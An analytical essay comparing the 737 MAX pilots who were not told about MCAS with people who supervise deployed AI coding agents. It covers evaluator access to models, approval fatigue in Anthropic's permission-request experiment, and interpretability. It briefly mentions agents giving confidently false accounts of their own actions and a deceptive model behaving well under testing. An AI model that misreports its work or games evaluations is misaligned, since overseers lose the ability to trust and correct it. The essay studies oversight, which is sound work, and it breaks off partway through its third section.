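# Access to AI model internals and the people who supervise deployed agents, compared with the 737 MAX pilots who were not told about MCAS

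## Who oversees an automated system, and what each of them can see

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flying out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610 automatically moved its horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots countered each movement, though not fully after the last few, and nothing in their manuals explained why the aircraft was doing this. A person who supervises an AI coding agent works under less pressure. A program shows a command that the agent has produced, perhaps one that deletes a folder, and waits for the person to approve or reject it. But like the pilots, that person has to judge the action of a machine that somebody else built, usually without knowing what inside the machine led to it.

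Companies that train AI models have the numbers that make up each model, can record what it computes, and can read the text it writes while working. Some people think this makes the overseers of AI better off than the 737 MAX pilots were. Whether it does depends on who has this access, what they have found by using it, how much of it reaches the companies and people who supervise agents at work, and whether it would help them if it did.

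### What MCAS did, and what the crew was for

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software that pushed the 737 MAX's nose down when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the software as Boeing first delivered it. MCAS activated when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that varied with speed. It then moved the stabilizer nose-down, and moved it back once the angle fell below the threshold. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle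 stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down again five seconds later.

The measurement came from one of two sensors on the fuselage. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on March 10, 2019, the gap was about 59 degrees. MCAS acted on the false reading on both flights, and both aircraft crashed within minutes of takeoff, killing 346 people in total.

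According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing expected pilots to deal with any malfunction of MCAS, although most of them did not know it existed. Boeing assumed that they would take the unwanted movement for a runaway stabilizer, a fault they had trained for, and would respond at once. It therefore rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer but did not reproduce a faulty sensor, so the test pilots never faced the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that this fault set off on the accident flights. Boeing had also removed MCAS from the flight crew operations manual (FCOM), which tells airline pilots how an aircraft's systems work and how to handle their failures. Indonesia's final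 report on the Lion Air crash, as The Phnom Penh Post quoted it, found that the manual and the crew's training "did not include information about MCAS".

### What there is to see of an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as editing files or running commands, through software tools. On its own, the model only turns an input into an output. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, which is everything except the model. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent's memory is stored, when checks run and when work stops. The agent works in a loop. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, its coding harness, the model gathers context, takes an action, checks the result and repeats until the task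 is done.

The harness can change results a good deal. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a test of 50 programming tasks on which one model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. Those scores represent one task and six tasks, too few to show how large the effect is in general. But they suggest that someone who knew everything about a model would still not know how an agent built on it would behave. The organisation that controls the harness is often not the one that trained the model.

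There are five things that somebody, somewhere, can inspect.

The weights are the innermost part of a model. They are the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model runs. Anyone who has them can run the model on any input, retrain it or examine its internal workings, but can learn almost nothing just by reading the numbers. Most leading developers keep their weights secret, though anyone may download those of open-weight models.

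Activations are the values the model computes from its weights and a particular input. They exist only while the model runs, and they can show what it is representing, including things that never appear in its output. Interpretability refers to the methods for working this out, and the model's internals are its weights and activations.

The next kind of information is the model's raw reasoning, the full text it writes for itself before and between its answers and actions. A supervisor with no training in machine learning can follow it because it is in ordinary language, and it often includes a plan or a motive before the agent acts. It can also be wrong. One developer interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) estimated that the agent's account of why it had done something was false about one time in ten, and worded as confidently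 as the rest.

The action log records the commands, file changes and other tool calls that an agent made. It comes from the harness, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as recording every step for tracing and debugging. The log shows what happened and in what order, but not why. It is the closest thing an agent has to a flight data recorder, and like the recorder it is most useful to people who read it afterwards.

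The last is documentation, which includes user manuals, such as the pilots' manual, and system cards, in which developers report their tests of a model at release. Readers can learn from it about behaviour that has not yet occurred on their own computers, which the other four reveal only with considerable work. But it contains only what the developer knew and chose to write down.

### Who fills which role

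The parties in the two cases line up roughly as follows.

| Aviation | AI agents | What they do | What they can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers | Developer: the company that trains the model | Build and test the system, write its documentation | Weights, activations, raw reasoning, unpublished test results; customers' logs where customers allow it |
| Airline | Deployer: the organisation that puts the agent to work | Chooses the system, sets the rules for its use | Documentation, harness settings, action logs |
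| Line pilot | Supervisor: the employee or end user who watches, approves or stops the agent | Catches failures as they occur | What the harness displays |
| Regulator (the Federal Aviation Administration, FAA) | Outside evaluator | Checks the maker's claims about safety | The model's outputs, sometimes its reasoning, seldom its internals |

The comparison in the bottom row is the weakest. The 737 MAX could not carry passengers until the FAA had certified it, whereas an outside evaluator of an AI model mostly sees what the developer agrees to show. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can question the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, and white-box access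 opens all of them and lets the evaluator retrain the model. The paper reports that in January 2026 evaluators often had only black-box access, and had days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise reports that such access remained at the developer's discretion. Even with its legal power, the FAA did not see everything clearly, since it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that several of these employees knew important facts about MCAS, and it found no sign that they had passed those facts on.

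Pilots and supervisors of agents also differ in training. An airline pilot must hold a licence and qualify on the type of aircraft, and both captains in the MAX crashes had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. Supervisors of agents are not licensed, and most have had no formal training on the agent they supervise. In mid-2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers who used agents at least weekly, 13 of whom had at least seven years of programming experience. Even in this group, one worked with an agent that another team had set up and had no say in which model it ran on, and another had mostly kept the default settings. These were heavy users at well-resourced companies, 12 of them at the same company as the researchers, so supervisors elsewhere probably know less.

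MCAS moved the stabilizer without anyone's approval, and the crew had to notice the movement and undo it. An agent can stop and wait for approval, which gives its supervisor time that the pilots never had. However, Claude Code now starts by default in a mode where a second model reviews most actions instead of the person.

The deepest difference between the two cases is that MCAS was fixed code. Its conditions fit into a few sentences, as above, and an engineer with the specification could work out on paper what it would do with a false sensor reading. A model has no such specification. Its developer writes a training procedure, which adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs score well. No weight corresponds to a rule such as "ask before deleting", and if the model does behave that way, the behaviour is spread over many weights that also affect other behaviours. The developer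 can therefore look at everything in the model and still be unable to say in advance what it will do.

### Access, looking and understanding

A company may be able to inspect its models without anyone knowing what is in them, because access, looking and understanding are separate conditions. A person has access to information if they could get it. They have looked if they got it and paid attention to it. They have understood it if they can draw correct conclusions from it about what the system will do. A failure at each point needs a different remedy. Disclosing a log can help a supervisor who never received it, but not one who already has it and does not read it.

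Even at Boeing, which designed MCAS, some people with access to the system misunderstood how it worked, though its logic was far simpler than any AI model's. In June 2016 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues by email what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. Another replied that "MCAS shuts down immediately". In both crashes, MCAS kept operating despite a faulty reading.

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer of the 737 MAX, approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on a single sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. He also did not know that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing recorded this finding six times in internal documents on MCAS between 2015 and 2018, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Teal told the committee's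 staff in 2020 that he had learned of it only while preparing for their interview.

The weak point in supervising agents seems to be that people don't look closely at the information they have. Most of the developers in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who checked logs or reasoning during a task mostly skimmed. The researchers suspect this was partly sensible, since the developers had split the work into small pieces and planned to review the results anyway.

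Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

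The experiment was limited because the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had something to lose, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing human approval with an automatic check. It is also unclear whether testers who wrongly approved a command had skipped it or had read it and missed the danger. But the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, and a tester who could recognise a dangerous command at the start could presumably still recognise one later. Habit or fatigue explains that decline better than ignorance does. Claude Code's users also rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, which gave them something more substantial to judge, but only 3% of single requests. Some of that gap must come from plans being easier to disagree with, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that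 supervisors simply approve whatever appears on the screen.

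## How MCAS was left out of the pilots' manuals

Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the 737 MAX pilots' manual two and a half years before the first crash. The fullest account of how this happened is the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, which the committee's Democratic majority staff published in September 2020. They worked from an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Their judgements are those of one party's staff and are harsh on Boeing throughout, but they quoted the company's emails and minutes at length, so readers can often see the evidence behind a judgement.

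### Why Boeing added MCAS and how it could fail

In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new aircraft in response, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 dates from 1967, when passengers often boarded by stairs, and it sits close to the ground. The engines on the previous model, the 737 Next Generation (NG), cleared the ground by 17 inches, compared with 29 on Boeing's 757. The larger engines would not fit in the same place, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing.

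Because of where the MAX's engines were mounted, added thrust could push an already high nose towards a stall, in which the wings lose their lift. For certification, test pilots also have to fly a hard, high-speed turn known as a wind-up turn, and the force they feel in the control column has to change smoothly as they pull back. On the MAX, that force slackened at a high angle of attack. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

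Boeing had already built a system called MCAS for the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. The tanker's version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabilizer only once each time it activated, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the column. The 737 MAX version had none of these protections and used one sensor per flight, alternating between the left and the right.

A single bad sensor could therefore make MCAS push the nose down again and again, and the switches on the control wheel only interrupted it. The pilot could resist by pulling back on the column, which moves the elevators, the smaller hinged surfaces behind the stabilizer. But the stabilizer can overpower the elevators if it moves far enough. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the column became too heavy to move after only two activations that the pilot didn't correct. To stop MCAS for good,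 the crew had to cut power to the stabilizer's electric motor with switches on the console between their seats.

Faults in angle-of-attack sensors were a known problem. The sensors stick out of the fuselage near the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports to the FAA since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. That is a small number for so many years of flying, but some faults could be expected in a large fleet that flies every day.

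As first designed, MCAS activated only at high speeds, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were above a threshold, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Test pilots then found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016 Boeing changed MCAS to activate at those speeds too, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Much of the argument about disclosure is over which of these two versions Boeing had described, and to whom.

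### The simulator test and the warning light

Boeing had reason to worry about pilots' reactions well before the redesign. On November 1, 2012, a stability and control engineer emailed two company test pilots about recent simulator sessions where the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn. One pilot, with help from a colleague, recognised the fault and dealt with it in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switch and found the result "catastrophic". The FAA uses that word for failures that are likely to kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

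The engineer then asked whether Boeing should rate the hazard "hazardous", on the grounds that pilots who knew about the system and had been trained on it would react fast enough, or "catastrophic", on the assumption that some would be too slow. Under FAA guidance, no single failed part should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have been hard to reconcile with a system that depended on one sensor.

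Two pilots flying one manoeuvre in a simulator are weak evidence of how airline pilots in general would react. More importantly, the engineer's question assumed that pilots would know about MCAS. Boeing's later internal documents on MCAS, called coordination sheets, rated the failure hazardous on the narrower assumption that pilots were trained to recognise a runaway stabilizer and worked as a team. Airline pilots did have that training. But by the time they flew the MAX, Boeing had removed the information about MCAS that its engineer had assumed in 2012 they would have, and as far as the committee's account shows, it had not repeated the test with pilots who lacked that information.

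Boeing issued the last of these sheets in June 2018, more than a year after the aircraft began carrying passengers. No rule specifically required Boeing to share the sheets with the FAA, and the company told the committee that it could find no record of having shared any of them.

On November 8, 2012, a week after the engineer's email, a Boeing design memo included a mock-up of an MCAS warning light for the cockpit. The light was meant to come on if MCAS failed to activate when needed, so it would have stayed off on both accident flights, where MCAS activated wrongly. But every pilot would have learned from the label that the aircraft had something called MCAS, and the manual would almost certainly have had to explain it.

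Boeing dropped the MCAS warning light. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of its commercial aircraft division, testified in 2019 that an existing warning light for another system, Speed Trim, covered the same function. In an email summarising a May 2014 meeting, an employee noted that an MCAS failure would count as minor with a warning and major without one, but asked whether it was acceptable to leave the warning out, since the crew would do little about the failure. Boeing used the same reasoning, that pilots don't need to know about what they cannot act on, when it explained why the manual left out MCAS.

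### The plan to call it Speed Trim

When pilots move from one version of an aircraft to another, the FAA decides how much extra training they need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Level A can mean reading a bulletin, Level B can mean a lecture or a computer course with a test, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted 737 NG pilots to need no more than Level B for the MAX. In December 2011, it had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. The committee calculated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under that contract. Simulators were also scarce. Even in January 2020, American Airlines had only one MAX simulator for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s.

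On May 4, 2013, Teal, the chief project engineer, sent senior colleagues a list of open risks. One was that training might exceed the goal of 16 hours or less of Level B, and he listed an autopilot change required by MCAS among the threats to that goal. Seven years later, he told the committee's staff that he did not recall MCAS ever being a concern for Level B training.

Later that month a group of employees met to discuss what to call the system. They wrote in Boeing's tracking database that "every new buzzword" cost Boeing and the airlines money because it meant changes to manuals and training. They proposed looking into dropping the name MCAS and treating the function as part of a revised Speed Trim, an older 737 system that also moves the stabilizer automatically. The group ultimately kept the name for internal use. According to an email of June 7, Boeing would describe MCAS outside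 the company as an addition to Speed Trim, because presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group also agreed that a presentation to the European regulator would match this description.

They then checked the plan with an authorized representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf and is supposed to put the FAA's interests first. The representative agreed to it. No senior managers attended the meeting, and the committee conceded that the episode might not be significant on its own. However, the employees recorded it in an official database and obtained a sign-off, so it was more than an informal exchange between colleagues.

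The description was not false, since MCAS was technically part of the Speed Trim System, but it left out what made MCAS different for a pilot. Indonesia's investigators pointed out that MCAS moves the stabilizer faster than Speed Trim does, and that a crew who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for Speed Trim's.

Despite the plan, Boeing also told a customer about MCAS by name. In July 2014 Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, and a colleague gave Southwest a 75-page presentation on crew training. According to two of its slides, MCAS automatically lowered the nose when the angle of attack passed a threshold, worked near a stall and outside normal flight, and moved the cockpit's trim wheel a little when it activated. This is the best evidence against the idea that Boeing kept MCAS secret from everyone outside the company. But the presentation helped the pilots very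 little, because Southwest did not pass the information on to them, and their union later sued Boeing over the omission. The slides also described the first, weaker design, and Boeing later had references to MCAS removed from the documents it gave to airlines.

The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group in Seattle, which decides what training pilots need, objected in a May 2015 memo to Boeing's plan to do without simulator training. The memo listed six new systems on the MAX that might call for more training, but MCAS was not among them. The committee thought this was partly because Boeing had presented MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, and partly because the limits on MCAS in the first design gave officials little cause for concern. Boeing had already announced in a July 2014 press release that NG pilots would not need a simulator course. The FAA did not make even a provisional decision until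 August 2016, when it agreed to Level B training and estimated that pilots could finish the computer course it approved in about two hours.

### March 30, 2016

The redesign and the deletion from the manual happened on the same morning. At 8:00, at a meeting of 737 MAX programme leaders in Everett, Washington, Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, approved the change that let MCAS act at lower speeds. At 11:16, Forkner emailed an official in the Aircraft Evaluation Group asking permission to remove MCAS from the FCOM and from training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning they would not notice it, and that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. In January 2017, Forkner also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables of differences between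 the NG and the MAX.

Forkner's description fitted the first design much better than the one his superiors had approved three hours earlier. The committee did not establish whether he knew this, which is the largest gap in its account. Its staff could not interview him, and they found no evidence that anyone had told him specifically about the redesign. Leverkuhn and Teal both believed somebody should have told Forkner and his team, but neither was certain that anybody had. Leverkuhn said he had not known about the request to the FAA, and Teal said he did not recall when he first learned of it.

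The timing looks suspicious but does not show whether Forkner knew about the redesign. If he did, he misled the FAA. Otherwise, Boeing had gone ahead with a major change to a flight-control system without making sure that the person negotiating the contents of the pilots' manuals knew about it, and MCAS could have been left out without anyone meaning to hide it.

In December 2015, an engineer who was also an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The same engineer raised a new concern in June 2016, after the deletion. A test pilot had found that MCAS kept countering his attempts to trim the aircraft. When another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he did not think it was, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position.

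Participants in a review meeting on June 22 raised the angle at which MCAS activated, to stop it from interfering with the trim at low speed. They correctly concluded that a false sensor reading would also set off other systems, including the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. They judged MCAS "small in comparison" and saw no need to redesign it for that case or do more flight tests. But they missed that the other alarms would make the stabilizer's movement harder to recognise.

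### Who knew what

Evidence collected by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure suggests that different people held different facts about the danger of MCAS, so saying that "Boeing knew" about it is too simple.

| Person or group | What they knew | What they did not know, or may not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers and test pilots working on MCAS | The 2012 simulator result; concerns about a single sensor (2015) and repeated activation (2016) | How these concerns would combine in a real failure |
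| At least four authorized representatives | The ten-second reaction and its "catastrophic" result | No sign that any of them told the FAA |
| Michael Teal, chief project engineer | That MCAS existed, and that Boeing was redesigning it | The single sensor, the repeated activation, the ten-second reaction |
| Keith Leverkuhn, general manager | That Boeing was redesigning MCAS | The ten-second reaction; Forkner's request to the FAA |
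| Mark Forkner, chief technical pilot | MCAS as first designed | Possibly the redesign |
| FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group | MCAS as first designed | The redesign, until after the Lion Air crash |
| Southwest Airlines | MCAS as first designed, from two slides | The ten-second reaction |
| Most line pilots | Nothing about MCAS until November 2018 | That it existed |

Teal told the committee's staff that he was responsible for the design, testing and certification of the aircraft, but the engineers reported to the heads of their own specialities, not directly to him. The committee thought this arrangement had weakened oversight inside the company. It also meant that information could stay in one group's documents for years without reaching the people whose decisions depended on it.

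Boeing's case shows that the people in a company who know a relevant fact may not be the ones who write to customers. If Forkner really was unaware of the redesign, he could have told pilots everything he knew and still given them an outdated description of the aircraft. Similarly, an AI developer may have access to its model's internals, but the employees who write to customers may not know what others in the company have learned from it.

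### An alert that did not work

The manual left out MCAS, and it was also wrong about the AOA Disagree alert, a message that appears on the pilots' display when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. The alert had been standard on the 737 NG since 2006, and Boeing meant it to be standard on the MAX. But on more than 80% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash, the alert could not appear.

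The fault began as an honest mistake. Boeing sold an optional dial that shows the angle of attack, and in January 2014 a Boeing requirement made the alert work only on aircraft that had this dial. The supplier that wrote the software, now called Collins Aerospace, asked for clarification, and that November Boeing reversed the requirement. Collins then delivered software in which the alert did not depend on the dial. In May 2015 Boeing reported a different bug, in which the alert could appear even when one of the sensors was supplying no valid data. Collins fixed it by having the software check that the dial was showing before it displayed the alert, which again limited the alert to aircraft with the dial. Boeing tested the fix, confirmed that the bug it had reported was gone, and accepted the software without noticing the side effect.

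Boeing noticed the missing alert in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. From then on, the failure was in not telling airlines and pilots. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe, and an authorized representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020, when Boeing planned to release a larger MAX. In October an employee argued that pilots should get a bulletin about "what they may be missing". A colleague preferred a less urgent notice to airlines, because the alert was not a safety item and crews had no procedure that depended on it. Boeing prepared the notice to airlines but never sent it.

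Boeing went on delivering aircraft with the fault. On August 16, 2018, a year after discovering it, Boeing issued a manual for Lion Air that still contained a picture of the alert and an explanation of when it would appear. By the time of the crash that October, about 200 aircraft were flying without a working alert. Boeing told the FAA about the fault only after the crash. Its first bulletin to pilots after the crash, on November 6, listed the alert among the signs of a bad sensor, "if the AOA indicator option is installed". Pilots could easily have missed that this meant the alert did not work on most aircraft.

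Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the alert was not critical to safety, and crews had no procedure for responding to it. But the sensors on both accident flights disagreed by far more than 10 degrees, so a working alert would have identified the faulty component while the other warnings suggested several different problems. The alert might have helped more on the evening before one of the crashes, when the same aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same bad sensor. The committee thought an alert on that flight could have led mechanics to the fault before anyone flew the aircraft again.

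Indonesia's investigators stressed a different harm. Because the manual described the alert as working, crews did not know that it would not activate when the sensors disagreed. The omission of MCAS left pilots uninformed, but the description of the alert could reasonably have led them to take the absence of a warning as a sign that the sensors were fine.

Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time, told Congress in October 2019 that the company had made a mistake, and Hamilton said he was not sure why it had not told customers. The FAA said that once the alert was part of the approved design, it was legally required to work on every MAX, whether or not it was necessary for safety.

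### Boeing's reasons

Boeing had some grounds for saying it had disclosed MCAS. In a letter to the committee in September 2020, its lawyer for regulatory affairs wrote that employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS over many years, using its name and calling it new. Boeing also said it had told regulators many times that MCAS could now act at low speeds, and that FAA staff had watched the expanded version operate during certification flights. The committee accepted part of this, writing that Boeing "did not hide MCAS from regulators, or even some airlines", and that some of the material it gave the FAA described MCAS as new.

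Muilenburg gave a different reason for leaving MCAS out of the manual. He testified that Boeing wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft and did not want to "add more information than what is useful". This is a sensible concern, because a manual that explained every function of every onboard computer would be hard to learn from and harder to use in an emergency. If an MCAS failure looked like a runaway stabilizer and required the same switches, a pilot could in principle deal with it without knowing which system was at fault.

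Leverkuhn and Teal also argued that keeping the NG and the MAX alike was more a matter of safety than cost. Leverkuhn said a pilot might fly one from Houston to Kansas City and the other on to Detroit, and should not have to keep remembering which was which. This is a good reason to make the two aircraft handle the same way, but a weaker reason to leave the software that does this out of the manuals, because the aircraft no longer handle alike when the software fails.

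The committee replied that Boeing's employees had written down their reasons in 2013, and that these were about money and regulatory scrutiny. Nothing in the minutes the committee quotes is about whether too much detail would confuse pilots. Boeing pointed out that the meeting's outcome was to keep the name MCAS. The committee answered that the manager and the authorized representative had apparently accepted the whole plan, including describing MCAS to outsiders as Speed Trim.

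The minutes are strong evidence about the naming plan, since employees wrote them at the time and had no reason to make themselves look worse. They are weaker evidence about the deletion, which came almost three years later. No one has shown that Forkner referred to the 2013 plan when he requested it. Both explanations could be true. People at Boeing may have sincerely believed that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS, and found it easy to believe because the alternative was expensive. The committee concluded that it was difficult to know whether Boeing had been deliberately deceptive or had shown poor judgement.

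Muilenburg's reason depended on pilots recognising the fault, but Boeing had a test result from 2012 in which one of its own pilots had been too slow. In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, the company still wrote to the FAA that its rationale for removing MCAS from training material "remains valid". By October, after the second crash, Hamilton was telling Congress that pilots wanted more information and that Boeing would put it in the manuals. In January 2020 the company recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots, which it had spent most of a decade trying to avoid.

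### What other investigators found about disclosure

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) examined how the FAA had come to approve MCAS. The review panel included experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities. In passages that the House committee quotes, the panel found that the FAA knew something about MCAS but received the information in fragments, with different pieces going to groups that were not in touch with each other. The documents that Boeing submitted for certification would not have told the FAA's technical staff key details, such as which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabilizer. Boeing had also failed to update some of the certification plans after the redesign.

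The panel thought that Boeing should have presented MCAS as a novel feature, because it worked very differently from the tanker's version. If the FAA's staff had fully understood it, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, which the agency uses to work through an unusual feature. The FAA wrote 88 of these for the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS. According to the panel, such a paper would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. This is a judgement about what might have happened, but it has some support, because FAA officials objected in 2015 to the new systems they knew about.

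Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) summed up the panel's finding as Boeing's failure to brief regulators adequately, though the panel also criticised the FAA for not keeping pace with increasingly complex aircraft. The members did not have to reach a consensus, according to Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts*, so outsiders cannot tell how many of them held a given view.

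After the Lion Air crash, FAA staff drafted their own review, which found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but no breach of the rules. If the review was right, the rules allowed a company to leave its regulator with a poor understanding of a system that could overpower the pilots' controls, and a stricter reading of them might not have put MCAS back in the manual.

### How the criminal cases ended

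Prosecutors charged both Forkner and Boeing with deceiving the government, but neither case ended in a conviction. A federal jury in Texas acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022.

The case against the company lasted much longer. The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States. According to Fortune (2025), prosecutors alleged that Boeing had deceived regulators about the flight-control system. The alleged victim was therefore the government, and the charge did not directly concern what Boeing had left out of the pilots' manuals. A later agreement would have required Boeing to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor did not approve it.

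Boeing and the Justice Department reached a deal on May 29, 2025, under which the department would drop the charge, according to the department. Boeing agreed to pay or invest a further $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the victims' families, and safety and quality measures. It could choose its own compliance consultant, whereas an earlier approach might have imposed an independent monitor. Fortune reported that the department argued a trial could end in a verdict that spared Boeing further punishment.

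O'Connor dismissed the case on November 6, 2025. In his order, which FlightGlobal quotes, he agreed with the families' lawyers that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public", but concluded that he had no authority to reject the government's decision. Some of the families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) ruled against them on March 31, 2026. The judges held, in a passage that Insurance Journal (2026) quotes, that the federal law on crime victims' rights does not give victims "an unlimited right" to appeal when prosecutors drop a case. The decision left the settlement in place, and no jury has heard the charge against Boeing.

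## Three views of the comparison

The pilots who flew with MCAS could not examine any part of it, although Boeing's engineers could examine all of it. There are at least three reasonable views of how AI compares. On the access view, AI's overseers are better placed than the pilots were, because developers can inspect and repair their models. On the position view, the pilots should be compared with the people who supervise deployed agents, not with developers. On the controls view, supervisors have little use for a model's internals and need clear alerts, firm limits on the agent and a way to stop it.

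These names and the numbered steps are reconstructions. The people mentioned under each view have argued for parts of it, mostly without aircraft in mind, and might well reject the rest.

### The access view

1. A developer can record everything its model computes, read its raw reasoning, and rerun it on any input as often as it likes.
2. By doing this the developer can find some faults before they cause harm, and better methods will let it find more.
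3. Once it has found a fault, the developer can correct it for every user at once.
4. The pilots could not inspect MCAS, rehearse its failures or change it.
5. Therefore AI's overseers, taken together, are better placed to deal with a hidden fault than the pilots were.

Rerunning a model is a more powerful test than rehearsing a failure in a flight simulator, as Boeing could, because a copy of a model is identical to the original, while a simulator reproduces only the effects that its builders and users think to include. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and the developer has kept the inputs, the developer can restart the model from the step before the mistake, change one sentence of the instructions and see whether the mistake recurs. The result may vary, because models usually choose their words partly at random, but the developer can repeat the trial a hundred times and count how often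 the mistake occurs, although it still has to think of the situations to test.

The ability to repair a system centrally also matters a good deal. Airlines kept flying with the original MCAS during the more than four months between the two MAX crashes. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can replace or withdraw it without touching anything its customers own. It cannot do this with an open-weight model, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using the faulty version.

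Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for inspecting models' internals in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He wanted a scan, comparable to an MRI, that would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it and scan it again to check whether the retraining had worked. He thought behavioural tests were insufficient because a deceptive model could behave well during them, and he compared relying on them to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

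Since then Amodei has put more emphasis on how long this will take. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong with AI, and argued that developers should slow down to make use of it. Interpretability was one of four areas he thought would benefit from the extra time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. In these passages he discusses what inspection could do for developers, not the position of people who supervise agents. His request for more time implies that he does not think inspection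 is good enough yet.

Amodei's 2025 essay also contains the best objection to the access view, which is that developers do not understand how their own models work. He called this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Anthropic had identified more than 30 million concepts in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found roughly 3% or less. In this respect developers are worse off than Boeing, whose engineers had a specification.

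A defender of the access view can reply that diagnosis does not require complete understanding. Doctors use brain scans without being able to explain thought, and Amodei argued that each advance in interpretability helps to some degree. In one exercise at Anthropic, several teams identified a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, and some used interpretability tools to do it. But they knew there was something to find, which a developer checking a new model does not. The reply shows that developers will find some faults by looking, but not that they will find the dangerous ones, or that a supervisor will be any better off when they miss one.

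### The position view

1. Boeing's engineers had full access to MCAS and could test and change it.
2. This did not protect the crews, who received neither a safe version of MCAS nor an account of how it could fail.
3. An AI developer is in Boeing's position, and the supervisor of a deployed agent is in the pilot's.
4. Therefore the developer's access does not by itself make a supervisor better placed than a pilot was.

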